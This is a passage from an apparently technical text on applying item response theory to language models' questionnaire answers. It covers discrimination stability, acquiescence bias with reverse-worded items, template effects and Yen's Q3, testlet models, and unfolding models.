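Refitting an item response model from different starting values can also show that its discrimination estimates are unstable. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of AI agents' benchmark results, tried to estimate a separate discrimination for hard tasks together with a term for how newer models do on them. The discrimination estimate varied from one random start to the next, and the newer-model term changed sign. Higher discrimination and an effect for newer models explained the same successes almost equally well,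 because the newer models were also the more able ones.

The fitting method can matter as much. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted 53 tables of benchmark results with two common methods. For the one-parameter model, the difficulties from the two methods had an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. The discriminations of the two-parameter model correlated at only 0.13. One method pulled them toward zero, while the other allowed only positive values. The researchers used the second method, but its estimates alone would not have shown how much the results depended on that choice.

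Refitting with each developer's models left out in turn is also useful. If the three models that disagreed in the example all come from one company, removing them leaves an item on which all the remaining models agree, and its discrimination goes from unlimited to undefined. The item had only separated that company's models from the rest. Kaat and Rimehaug's *Investigating parameter stability in the presence of high slopes* gives two other possible sources of inflated slopes in human data. Respondents may be crowded at one end of the scale, or items may depend on each other, which can happen when they share wording.

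### Police scenarios answered by personas

Running one prompt repeatedly in fresh contexts yields no covariance between items, but varying the persona can produce a lot of it. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a situational judgment test, which describes a realistic situation and asks the respondent to choose what to do. Experts wrote 20 scenarios for police officers, and a language model expanded them to 4,000. Each scenario offers six reasonable actions, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

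The respondents were invented officers. GPT-4.1 wrote their profiles from demographic data, summaries of police memoirs and archetypes such as the Enforcer, the Reciprocator and the lazy Avoider. Because the actions have no order, the researchers used a model with six trait positions per persona. The probability of choosing action k is proportional to

exp(c_k + aθ_k)

where c_k is the action's general appeal in that scenario and θ_k is the persona's position on the trait the action represents. Each scenario has a single discrimination a, which multiplies all six positions. At a = 1.6, roughly the average in the fit, one extra unit of agreeableness multiplies the odds of the agreeable action against any other by about five.

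Yost and colleagues fitted this model to 250 personas and 150 scenarios. Discrimination was above 1.0 for 76 percent of the scenarios and below 0.5 for four of them (2.7 percent). The prior, a half-normal distribution with scale 1, puts only 32 percent of its probability above 1.0 and 38 percent below 0.5, so the answers must have raised most of the estimates.

Part of the steepness comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They sampled five answers for each persona and scenario and kept the most frequent. If a persona is choosing between two actions and picks one with probability 0.7, that action will be the majority answer among five samples with probability 0.84. The log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.64, so majority answers have nearly twice the discrimination of single answers. By this rough calculation, a discrimination of 1.0 for single answers would appear as about 1.9 in the published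 fit, where only 27 percent of the scenarios have a discrimination above 2.0.

The discriminations also provide little information about some of the six traits. Across the personas, 56 percent of the choices went to the conscientious action, 21 percent to the honest one, and only 2 percent to the emotional one, or about three choices per persona on average in 150 scenarios. A scenario's discrimination must therefore depend largely on how personas split between following procedure and being honest and modest.

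The paper attributes 3.75 percent of the variance in responses to personas and 39 percent to scenarios. These percentages are probably not meaningful evidence against strong discrimination, because the calculation seems to treat arbitrary labels as quantities. The fit codes the six traits from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order. Given the overall shares of choices in the paper, those codes would have a variance of 2.37, close to the published total of 2.40. Numbering the traits differently would therefore change the percentages.

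The discriminations are better evidence. They show that in most of the scenarios, officers described differently make different choices, as a test of persona-playing requires. The same scenarios might not distinguish between language models without personas, because default models may differ little on these traits or may differ on other traits instead.

### Do item parameters transfer?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether discriminations carry over to other settings. Both used ability items, which have correct answers, so they do not directly show what happens with value items.

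In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared language models with students on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests. A question's human discrimination is the correlation between students' answering it correctly and their total scores. In the first of two attempts to recover these values, they asked 42 language models, under four prompts each, to predict a question's discrimination after reading it. Among questions at the same level of English, the predictions had a median rank correlation of 0.012 with the human values.

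For the second method, the models answered the questions themselves. Combining 42 models with four prompts gave 168 rows. The researchers then correlated success on each question with the score on the other questions at its level. If every row had the same result on a question, the correlation was undefined, so they set it to zero. The resulting discriminations had a rank correlation of 0.231 with the human ones.

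Even that figure partly reflects how hard the questions are. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the human discrimination values among questions that were about equally difficult for the language models, the average correlation was still 0.095. Ranking the questions only by their difficulty for students gave a correlation of 0.246, slightly higher than the one from the language models' answers.

The prompts made little difference. Three of them told the model to be a weak, average or good student, but the good students scored only 0.56 percentage points higher than the weak ones on average. The four prompts of a single model gave a correlation of −0.006, compared with 0.210 for the 42 models with no student role. The useful covariance therefore came from differences between models. The main result ranged from 0.169 to 0.253 when leaving out one model family at a time, so it also depended somewhat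 on which models were included.

Dhar and colleagues changed the language of the items and kept the same language models. They tested 102 models on math problems in 11 languages and 103 models on questions from a translated version of MMLU in seven languages. In the two-parameter fits, item difficulties had an average rank correlation between languages of 0.48 for the math problems and 0.47 for MMLU. The average correlation for item discriminations was about 0.10 on both benchmarks.

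Noise in the estimates doesn't account for most of the difference in discriminations between languages. When the researchers split the models into random halves and fitted the same math problems in the same language to each half, the two sets of discriminations correlated at 0.61. A standard correction implies a reliability of about 0.76 for the full set of models. With perfectly precise estimates, the correlation between languages would rise only from 0.10 to about 0.14. The researchers conclude that discrimination reflects features of an item's wording in a particular language. The models' abilities may also contribute, since the order of the models and the gaps between them can differ between Telugu and English.

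Using unstable discriminations to choose items for a shortened test can make it rank models less accurately. Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the MMLU items in each language and subject, then checked how well those items ranked models left out of the fit. The median rank correlation with the full test was 0.93 when they selected items using only the difficulties from the two-parameter model, and 0.83 when they also used the discriminations.

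These results are a reason to test whether value items separate models in the same way as they separate people, which political scales calibrated on people assume. An analyst with enough models could estimate the items' discriminations separately for models and for people, then compare them. The analyst could also compare discriminations across translations of a questionnaire.

### How a habit of agreeing reverses the sign

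Reverse-worded items make one kind of unwanted covariance visible. In their comparison of language models with people, Meyer and colleagues write an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + β + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the trait on that scale, and ε is noise. The sign k is 1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. The respondent's bias β pushes every answer toward the same end of the scale, whatever the item is about.

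Recoding turns a reverse-worded answer x into 2m − x. Apart from noise, a forward-worded item then equals θ + β and a recoded reverse-worded item equals θ − β. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between two items worded in the same direction is var(θ) + var(β). Between items worded in opposite directions it is

var(θ) − var(β)

When bias varies more than the trait, the covariances between the two groups of items are negative. A one-trait model can reproduce these only by giving the groups discriminations of opposite sign.

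The table shows approximate results for a long questionnaire with half its items forward-worded and half reverse-worded. Trait and bias variances sum to 1, and the noise variance is 0.5. The analyst sets the direction of the scale so that forward-worded items are positive.

| Respondents and fit | Share of bias | Correlation between opposite wordings | a, forward-worded | a, reverse-worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
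| Like the human sample | 15% | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Like the language models | 85% | −0.47 | 1.9 | −1.9 |
| Like the language models, with a > 0 forced | 85% | −0.47 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the second row, the negative signs indicate that something other than the trait separates the respondents. Forcing every discrimination to be positive removes this evidence. The program can no longer represent the negative correlations, so it fits one group of items and sets the discriminations of the other group to about zero. The reverse-worded items then look weak. An analyst who drops them is left with a questionnaire worded in one direction, high positive discriminations and a scale on which 85 percent of the systematic variation is bias. From other starting values, the same program could fit the reverse-worded items instead.

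Many programs and priors, including the half-normal prior in the police study, force discriminations to be positive. This is reasonable for ability items, where a negative discrimination usually means a faulty question or answer key. For value items, it is safer to first fit a model that allows discriminations of either sign and fixes only the direction of the scale.

The sign reversal also occurs in people. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* analyzed Brazilian public school students' answers before and after correcting for the habit of agreeing. Without the correction, many reverse-worded items moved to a separate factor, on which they had the opposite sign from forward-worded items.

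### Separating the bias from the trait

To estimate the two parts of the equation, Meyer and colleagues start from each respondent's average forward-worded answer (F) and average unrecoded reverse-worded answer (R). Half the difference isolates the trait, and half the sum isolates the bias:

θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

β̂ = (F + R)/2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with F = 4.2 and R = 3.4 has an estimated trait of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8. Scoring only its forward-worded items would give a trait estimate of 4.2. Five of the 56 language models gave the same number for every item. The trait estimate for such a model is the midpoint of the scale, and the number it repeats affects only the bias estimate.

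The share of bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R across respondents. For neuroticism, the language models' correlation is +0.68, so their share of bias is 84 percent. The estimates for people vary along the trait and stay near zero on bias, while those for language models cluster near the middle of the trait and vary in bias. With the five constant responders removed, the language models' correlations were between +0.55 and +0.74.

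"Habit of agreeing" is a slightly misleading name for what separates these models, because some lean toward the high end of the answer scale and others toward the low end. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple explanation based on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to please their users, because sycophancy should push all the models the same way.

A positive correlation between F and R could also arise if a model overlooked the "not" in a negated statement and answered the reverse-worded item as if it were forward-worded. Excluding reverse-worded items that contain negations changed the correlations by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations are unlikely to be the main cause.

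The result also held across a wider set of 29 questionnaires and choice tasks. The proportion of reverse-worded items in an instrument correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between its recoded items in the language models, and at −0.41 in people. The correlation in the models stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when the researchers showed earlier items in the context, read the option probabilities directly or reversed the order of the options. Among the open models, which range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decrease was not statistically significant for any trait.

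For simplicity, the equation gives all items the same sensitivity to trait and bias, and it omits item difficulties and preferences for extreme or middle options. A fuller approach adds the bias to the item response model as a second dimension that affects the answers to every item equally before reverse-worded items are recoded. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* describes the factor-analysis version of this, the random intercept model, and notes that it makes sense only for scales with reverse-worded items. If every item is worded in the same direction, trait and bias affect the answers in the same way, and no statistical model can separate them.

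Modeling wording effects may correct the item parameters without correcting the scores. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* tested random intercept models and reached the conclusion in its title. Balanced wording is more dependable, because a constant bias cancels out of F − R whether or not the analyst models it.

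## What goes wrong when items share a template?

Reverse-worded items guard against a lean toward one end of the answer scale, but not against opinions that shift with the format of the question. Suppose a language model answers further to the left when a question comes as a story about a named person than when it comes as a bare statement. Its answers to ten such stories then share a shift that doesn't come from the political trait. A template effect is a respondent's shared deviation on all items written in the same format or wording. It violates local independence because answers to those items stay correlated even among respondents with the same trait position.

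### Independent draws and dependent items

A language model's answers in fresh contexts are independent given all of its answer probabilities. Item response models make the stronger assumption that the answers are independent given only θ, a single number used in place of all those probabilities.

Answers to two items that share a template can correlate even among language models with the same trait position. For example, a group of models might all have θ = 0 and answer two such items with a = 1 and b = 0. If the template leads half the models to answer as if their position were 1, and the other half as if it were −1, the first half agrees with each item with probability 0.73 and the second half with probability 0.27. Each model's two answers are independent, but the share of the group that agrees with both items is the average of 0.73² and 0.27², or 0.30, whereas local independence requires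 0.25. Across the group, the two answers correlate at 0.21. The order of the answer options, a recurring phrase or a common scenario could each shift models' answers in this way.

Leaving earlier answers in the context adds a different kind of dependence, which can arise even among the runs of one model. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) distinguishes cases where one answer depends on another from cases where a group of items measures something extra. Its example of the first kind is a health questionnaire on which anyone who can walk several miles must also be able to walk one. A language model that can see its answer to "The state should cap rents" will probably repeat it for "There should be a legal limit on rents". Asking each item in a fresh context removes this influence but does not remove template effects.

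### Precision that isn't there

Ten items with a = 1 each have information 0.25 at θ = b. Together they have 2.5, which gives a standard error of 0.63. Now suppose an analyst adds four close rewordings of each item, and every respondent answers all five versions alike. The formula counts fifty items, with information 12.5 and a standard error of 0.28, though nothing new has been learned about the trait. (When a model's answers vary from draw to draw, the extra versions do reduce sampling noise. They still don't show how the model would respond to other subjects.)

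When items on fifty different subjects share a template, a language model's answers can reflect its trait position plus the template's effect on that model. If this effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across models, half that of the trait, the error variance is about 0.08 from the limited number of answers plus 0.25 from the template. The actual standard error is therefore about 0.57, twice what the program reports. Adding more items with the same template cannot bring it below 0.5.

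*Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (Luo, 2018) lists other known consequences in educational tests, including biased item parameters and examinees placed in the wrong performance category.

### How the template becomes the trait

A fitting program searches for whatever best explains the correlations in the table, and a strong template effect can explain more of them than the intended trait does. Suppose a questionnaire has twelve items, and the leaning behind each correlates at 0.5 with the trait. Eight of the items share a template, and their leanings also correlate at 0.6 with the template effect. The leanings behind any two templated items then correlate at 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61, and those behind every other pair at 0.5² = 0.25.

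All twelve items measure the trait equally well, with a discrimination of about 1.0. But a least-squares fit with one trait estimates discriminations of about 2.1 for the eight templated items and 0.6 for the other four. The fitted trait is close to what the eight items have in common, and 59 percent of that is the template effect. If the analyst shortens the questionnaire by keeping the items with the highest discriminations, only templated ones remain.

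At that point, no test based on the answers can detect the problem, just as no such test can separate the trait from bias when all the items are worded in the same direction.

### Yen's Q3, step by step

The most common check for local dependence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The analyst fits the item response model and estimates every respondent's position on the trait. Each answer is coded 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and the analyst subtracts the model's predicted probability of agreement from it to get a residual. A respondent who agrees with an item at a predicted probability of 0.7 has a residual of 0.3, and one who disagrees has a residual of −0.7. Q3 for a pair of items is the correlation between their residuals across respondents. It should be near zero if the items share only the trait. It is positive if respondents who unexpectedly agree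 with one item tend to unexpectedly agree with the other.

In practice, Q3 values center slightly below zero because each θ is estimated from the same answers, which makes each respondent's residuals roughly cancel out. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation that the expected value with n items is about −1/(n − 1). Many analysts therefore use an adjusted Q3, which subtracts the average over all item pairs.

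There is no agreed cut-off for Q3. Christensen and colleagues found published studies using values from 0.1 to 0.7, often without justification, and 0.2 is the most familiar. They reanalyzed teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity. The average Q3 was −0.12, very close to the −0.125 that the approximation predicts. Q3 was 0.34 for "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn", and 0.26 for "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively". A cut-off of 0.2 flags both pairs, and 0.1 flags three more. A cut-off of 0.3 flags only the first pair, and 0.7 flags none.

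To replace such rules of thumb, Christensen and colleagues recommend a parametric bootstrap. The analyst uses the fitted one-parameter model to simulate thousands of tables of the same size under local independence, and records the largest Q3 in each. For the Danish ratings, the largest value exceeded 0.24 in only 1 percent of 10,000 simulated tables, so the observed 0.34 is strong evidence of dependence. In their simulations with 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 respondents, a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average usually indicated dependence. The paper on the chiropractors' questionnaire reported Q3 values from −0.37 to 0.26 and concluded that local independence held, but by this guide at least one pair of items was probably dependent.

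### Why Q3 is hard to use with language models

The critical values rose as the number of respondents fell, and Christensen and colleagues did not simulate samples smaller than 200. By a rough calculation that treats residuals as independent normal variables, about 14 percent of item pairs would have residual correlations above 0.2 by chance with 30 respondents. On a 20-item questionnaire, that is 27 of the 190 pairs, compared with fewer than one pair with 200 respondents. With six respondents, the share is about 35 percent.

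More runs per model do not solve this, because the template effects still come from the same few models. A bootstrap for six models with 105 runs each has to simulate six trait positions and repeat each one 105 times, instead of drawing 630 separate positions.

Q3 can also be small when a shared template causes large errors, because most of the variation in a single yes-or-no answer is chance, which hides the shared deviation. In the example with two groups of models, a template effect of 1 in either direction produced a correlation of only 0.21 between single answers. An effect half that size is enough to double the real error of a fifty-item questionnaire, but it produces a correlation of 0.06, which is below every common cut-off.

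Language models have an advantage over people here because researchers can ask them the same question many times. If the analyst averages 25 answers per cell before computing residuals, the correlation of 0.06 rises to about 0.61, assuming the models have no other deviations on those items. The usual cut-offs were worked out for single answers, so they do not apply to these averages. The bootstrap has to average simulated answers in the same way.

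### Testlet and bifactor models

Once the analyst knows which items share a template, the model can include the template effect. Educational testers call a group of items about one reading passage a testlet, and the two-parameter testlet model adds a term for it:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b + γ)))

Here γ (gamma) is the respondent's deviation on that testlet, or template. Each respondent has one γ per template, and γ averages zero across respondents. The variance of γ measures the strength of the template effect. If it is zero, the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. Luo writes the term with a minus sign, which only reverses the direction of γ.

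The testlet model is a special case of the bifactor model, in which every item depends on one general trait and one specific factor:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_g θ + a_s s + d)))

Here s is the respondent's position on the specific factor, scaled to have standard deviation 1, and d is the item's intercept. The discriminations a_g and a_s can take any values. In the testlet model, a_s must equal a_g times the standard deviation of γ, so an item's dependence on the template must be proportional to its dependence on the trait.

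This restriction is reasonable for a reading passage but questionable for some features of prompts. Suppose a language model is more likely to choose whichever option comes first, and this adds 0.5 to the log-odds of agreeing on every item. The testlet model cannot represent that constant shift because it multiplies γ by each item's a. With γ = 0.5, it adds 1.0 to the log-odds for an item with a = 2 and only 0.25 for an item with a = 0.5. A bifactor model with the same a_s for every item in the template would fit better, and would have fewer parameters than one with a free a_s for each item.

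Both models need more respondents than most studies of language models have. Luo simulated 30 items in six testlets with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 respondents and compared three estimation methods. The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, but only the Bayesian method always converged when the sample and the testlet variance were both small. The earlier testlet simulations that Luo reviews used samples of 200 or more. With 40 language models as respondents, a Bayesian program will still estimate the variance of γ, but the estimate may depend heavily on the prior.

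When items are nearly copies of each other, the analyst can use a simpler remedy: add up the answers to the copies and treat the total as one item with ordered options, which the graded response model can handle. Five versions of a statement about rents would count as one item with six possible scores, and the inflated precision would disappear. In the Danish data, merging the two dependent pairs gave a better fit and more information than deleting items.

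### Does dependence follow the wording?

The largest check with language models as respondents used capability benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted item response models to results from about 3,500 to 4,700 language models on each of five benchmarks. The average Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011. The adjusted Q3 exceeded 0.20 for 1.1 percent of item pairs on ARC, a set of science questions, and 1.0 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text. The highest share was 2.1 percent, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

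Li and colleagues attribute the flagged pairs to shared templates or overlapping topics, but do not test which. With thousands of respondents, chance is unlikely to explain values this high. The result is more reassuring about benchmarks of this kind than about value questionnaires. Benchmark items differ widely in content and models differ greatly in ability, so ability may well explain most of the correlation between items. Q3 would also fail to detect the effect of a format shared by a whole benchmark, because that effect would become part of the fitted ability.

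Two other studies examined how leftover dependence relates to the text of the items. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether language models' answers met a list of criteria. The criteria are the items, each judged answer is a row in their tables, and θ is the answer's quality. Among the pairs of criteria with the most similar text, the share with leftover dependence was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than in simulated data without dependence. Among the least similar pairs, the share differed from the simulated data by at most 0.7 points.

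The other study, *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (Huang, Zhang and Chang, 2026), fitted a graded response model to 35,278 people's answers to 36 items about close relationships. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how similar each pair of items was in wording and meaning. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the model's residual correlations, compared with −0.10 and 0.06 for two simpler measures of word overlap.

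Neither study isolates the effect of a shared template, because similar items usually also have similar content. Two criteria that require the same fact will receive the same verdict however they are worded. Huang and colleagues gave meaning a weight of 70 percent in their ratings. They also fitted one trait to a questionnaire designed to measure two, anxiety and avoidance. Two anxiety items would have correlated residuals in such a fit even if they shared no wording.

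### Subscales that run together

Another symptom is that language models' answers can fail to distinguish a questionnaire's subscales. *Plausible but Not Valid*, the study of personas built from profile cards, used four questionnaires about work, with a total of 68 items in 12 subscales such as task performance and dedication. To test whether respondents kept the subscales apart, it divided the typical correlation between items from two subscales by the typical correlation between items within the same subscale. A ratio of 0.85 or more means the two subscales are hardly distinguishable.

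Of the 12 pairs of subscales within an instrument, 4 (33 percent) failed this test among the human employees, compared with an average of 67 percent among the personas. Only one of the 37 language models, Qwen 3.5 397B, matched the human rate, and the two worst models failed on 11 of the 12 pairs. A general factor also explained more of the common variation in the personas' answers than in the employees', by 8 to 12 percentage points on average.

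The paper suggests two explanations. A model may reduce a detailed profile to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answer every favorable item accordingly. Or it may choose a number for positive statements early on and reuse it for later items with similar wording. The first effect would remain if each item were asked in a fresh context, but the second would mostly disappear. The study cannot distinguish them because it computed these ratios only for runs with all 68 items in one prompt.

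In a smaller comparison in the same study, giving five of the models the questionnaire in 12 separate calls changed their average subscale scores, in one case by 1.26 standard deviations. Translating the items from Lithuanian into English changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeated runs. These results suggest that the models are sensitive to format, but they do not establish a template effect, which would require the same model to shift in the same direction across items.

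The 67 percent comes from instruments about work, so it is not an estimate for value questionnaires. It is still a reason to be cautious about a good one-trait fit. If personas do not distinguish between subscales that people do, a single trait will explain the personas' answers well, and the items will look highly discriminating.

### When a model recognizes what an item measures

The best evidence on value items concerns a cue shared by all the items about one value. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed seven language models questionnaire items, each with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. The items came from a Big Five personality questionnaire and the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people with various priorities and asks how similar the respondent is to each.

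They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. A perfect score is 1. The average F1 was 0.69 and 0.72 on two versions of the values questionnaire, and 0.83 and 0.80 on two versions of the personality questionnaire. It was 0.09, close to guessing, on replies to realistic user requests, which human raters had linked to the same values and traits.

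When six items are obviously about benevolence, a model's answers to all six could reflect its general response to that word. To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to make the theme less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on the value or trait each item was about.

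| Questionnaire | Original items | Rewritten items | Models in which the share fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values (40 items) | 53% | 43% | 5 of 8 |
| Personality (44 items) | 49% | 24% | 8 of 8 |

The effect is clear for personality but only suggestive for values (p = 0.078). The rewriting may have changed the value items too little to settle the question, since recognition of them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. A comparison of four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also suggests an effect for values. The share rose from 42 to 61 percent for the original value items but stayed at 45 percent for the rewritten ones.

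These percentages describe consistency within one language model. Recognition inflates discrimination only when language models differ in how they respond to the theme. Q3 is then unlikely to detect the problem, because an item response model fitted to the benevolence items would estimate the response to the theme as the trait.

### Crossing content with template

Researchers can separate template effects from the trait by varying subject and template independently in the questionnaire. If all the tax items are bare statements and all the immigration items are stories, a template effect looks the same as an opinion about immigration. In a crossed design, each subject appears in every template, so ten subjects in five templates make fifty items. The templates can differ in sentence frame, option order, direction of wording or language. Answering all fifty items would tire people, but a language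 model can answer each one in a fresh context.

Crossing reduces precision very little. The table gives the approximate error in θ for fifty items with a = 1 at θ = b. Template effects again have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each model now also has subject effects with the same standard deviation.

| Design | Reported error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subjects, five versions each, one template | 0.28 | 0.60 |
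| 50 subjects, one template | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 10 subjects, each in five templates | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 50 subjects, ten in each of five templates | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Spreading the items over several templates helps far more here than adding subjects. The last design is slightly more precise than the crossed one, but each subject sees only one format, so the analyst has to assume that the groups of ten subjects are comparable. A compromise is to repeat only some of the subjects across templates.

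Song and colleagues used a small version of this design for option order. They presented each answer scale both from high to low and from low to high, then averaged the results. Averaging cancels a constant preference for the first position. Also keeping the two orders as separate columns would show how large that preference is in each model.

If there are too few language models to fit a testlet model, the analyst can still run a simple check with a crossed questionnaire. The analyst scores each language model separately on each template, using enough sampled answers to make sampling noise negligible, and correlates the scores across models. If template effects have a quarter of the trait's variance, the correlation between two templates will be about 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and if the variances are equal it will be about 0.5. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent interval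 from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the check can detect a serious problem but not measure it precisely. A later fit can include the prompt as a separate level.

All these templates are still questionnaire formats, which may themselves affect the answers. Song and colleagues ranked ten values for each of eight models. The rankings from the longer and shorter versions of the values questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74. They then ranked the values by how probable each model found prewritten replies to users' requests, and these rankings correlated with the two questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. Some of that gap may come from comparing ratings with the probabilities of whole replies. To find out how much, researchers could include ordinary requests for advice among the crossed templates and score the models' stated positions the same way in every template.

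## Must agreement keep rising along the scale?

The one-parameter, two-parameter and graded response models all assume that agreement keeps rising with trait position. If it does not, even a questionnaire with well-varied templates can mislead. The assumption is most likely to fail for moderate statements, because respondents both above and below a statement's position on the scale can reject it.

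Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, give the example of a survey question that asks whether respondents agree that the current enforcement of US immigration laws is fine. A conservative may disagree because enforcement is too lax, and a liberal because it is too harsh. A standard model treats their shared answer as evidence that they hold similar views.

### What a two-parameter fit reports

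Suppose equal numbers of respondents are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a left–right scale, and their probabilities of agreeing with a moderate statement are 0.10, 0.53, 0.90, 0.53 and 0.10. Agreement depends on position, but the covariance between the two is zero because the left and right halves cancel. If other items fix the scale, a two-parameter fit gives this statement a discrimination of about zero, and an analyst who drops items with low discrimination will discard it.

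The result also depends on which respondents are in the table. The statement's discrimination is clearly positive with only those at −2, −1 and 0, and just as clearly negative with only those at 0, 1 and 2.

Two moderate statements of this kind correlate with each other at 0.37, but neither correlates with an item of difficulty 0 on which agreement rises steadily along the scale. A two-dimensional fit therefore tends to give the moderate statements a separate dimension. That dimension is spurious because it measures distance from the center, which the position on the first dimension already determines.

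When most of the items are moderate, a model can misplace respondents along the whole scale. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, reanalyzed the answers of 2,621 Americans to ten statements about immigration, only a few of them partisan. The graded response model ranked the respondents in an order that seemed unrelated to party. It also gave slopes in the same direction to a statement that all undocumented immigrants should have to leave and a statement that the country does not need a wall along the entire Mexican border. People who agree with one of these should mostly reject the other. The likely reason is that the moderate items correlated with one another, and the estimated trait reflected what they had in common.

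### Unfolding models

In an unfolding model, agreement is most likely when the statement lies closest to the respondent, and becomes less likely with distance in either direction. The main example is the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin published in 2000. It splits each answer according to the reason for it. A yes-or-no item has four hidden answers, in this order: disagree from below, agree from below, agree from above, and disagree from above. They follow the generalized partial credit model, so each has a weight. If the statement's location is δ (delta) and x = θ − δ, the weights are

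w₁ = 1, w₂ = exp(a(x + c)), w₃ = exp(a(2x + c)), w₄ = exp(3ax)

The data show only whether the respondent agreed, so the model adds up the two ways of agreeing:

P(agree) = (w₂ + w₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The discrimination a sets how sharply agreement falls off, and c is roughly the distance at which agreement falls to one half. The probabilities in the five-position example come from a = 2.2, c = 1 and δ = 0. At θ = 1 the weights are 1, 81, 735 and 735, so the probability of agreement is 816 / 1,552, or 0.53. Items with more options have more hidden answers, but the calculation is the same.

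The model has one more parameter per item than the standard models. It can also fit partisan statements if δ is far enough out that the curve only rises, or only falls, across the respondents' range.

However, its curves are symmetric around δ, which is often unrealistic. For example, one of the ten immigration statements would let undocumented immigrants stay if they learn English and pay a significant fine. Lei and Rodriguez fitted a more flexible unfolding model, in which the far left rejected this statement much more mildly than the far right did. They compared the models by WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new answers (lower is better). The graded response model scored 77,064, the symmetric unfolding model 69,431 and their own model 68,591. With some 26,200 answers, this means that the symmetric unfolding model gives a typical answer about 16 percent more probability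 than the graded response model does, and their own model raises that by less than 2 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the curves turn down at all.

A drawback of unfolding is that disagreement with a moderate statement shows that the respondent is far from it, but not on which side. In the symmetric model, 61 percent of the survey's respondents had more than one plausible position, compared with 8.1 percent in the flexible model. Lei and Rodriguez advise against short questionnaires made up mostly of moderate statements. A language model that answers moderate statements but refuses pointed ones would be hard to place for the same reason.

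### Two meanings of "ideal point"

An ideal point is the position on the scale that a respondent likes best. Psychologists often use "ideal point models" to mean unfolding models, but political scientists usually use the term for models of legislators' votes, such as the one Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) present in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*. For yes-or-no votes, many of these voting models reduce to the two-parameter model. Jackman (2001) used this equivalence, already well known by then, in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*.

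The reduction takes one line of algebra. A legislator at θ chooses between a bill at position y and the status quo at position n. The utility of each option is minus its squared distance from θ, plus random noise. Without the noise, the bill's advantage is

−(θ − y)² + (θ − n)² = 2(y − n)(θ − (y + n)/2)

The θ² terms cancel, leaving a(θ − b), where a = 2(y − n) and b is halfway between the two options. Suppose the status quo is at 0 and the bill is at 1. A legislator at 5 would like something far more radical, but still prefers the bill, which is 4 units away, to the status quo, which is 5 units away. Support therefore keeps rising along the scale, even though every legislator has a single favorite position.

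This works only if there are exactly two options with fixed positions. A survey statement describes one position, and a respondent who rejects it may prefer something on either side. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) represents this by giving "no" two positions, one on each side of "yes". Moving one of them infinitely far away turns the model into the normal-distribution version of the two-parameter model. The unfolding model predicted votes in the US House of Representatives from 1987 to 2022 better than the standard model, so the assumption of two options can fail even in a legislature. Members at the extremes sometimes vote against their own party's bill because it does not go far enough.

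A language model that rates a bare statement is like the survey respondent, while one that votes on a described bill, as in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, is closer to the legislator.

### Too much or too little of a tendency

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply a similar curve to success instead of agreement. They study propensities, or systematic tendencies such as risk aversion. In one example, a respondent chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious respondent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so too much or too little risk aversion leads to the wrong choice.

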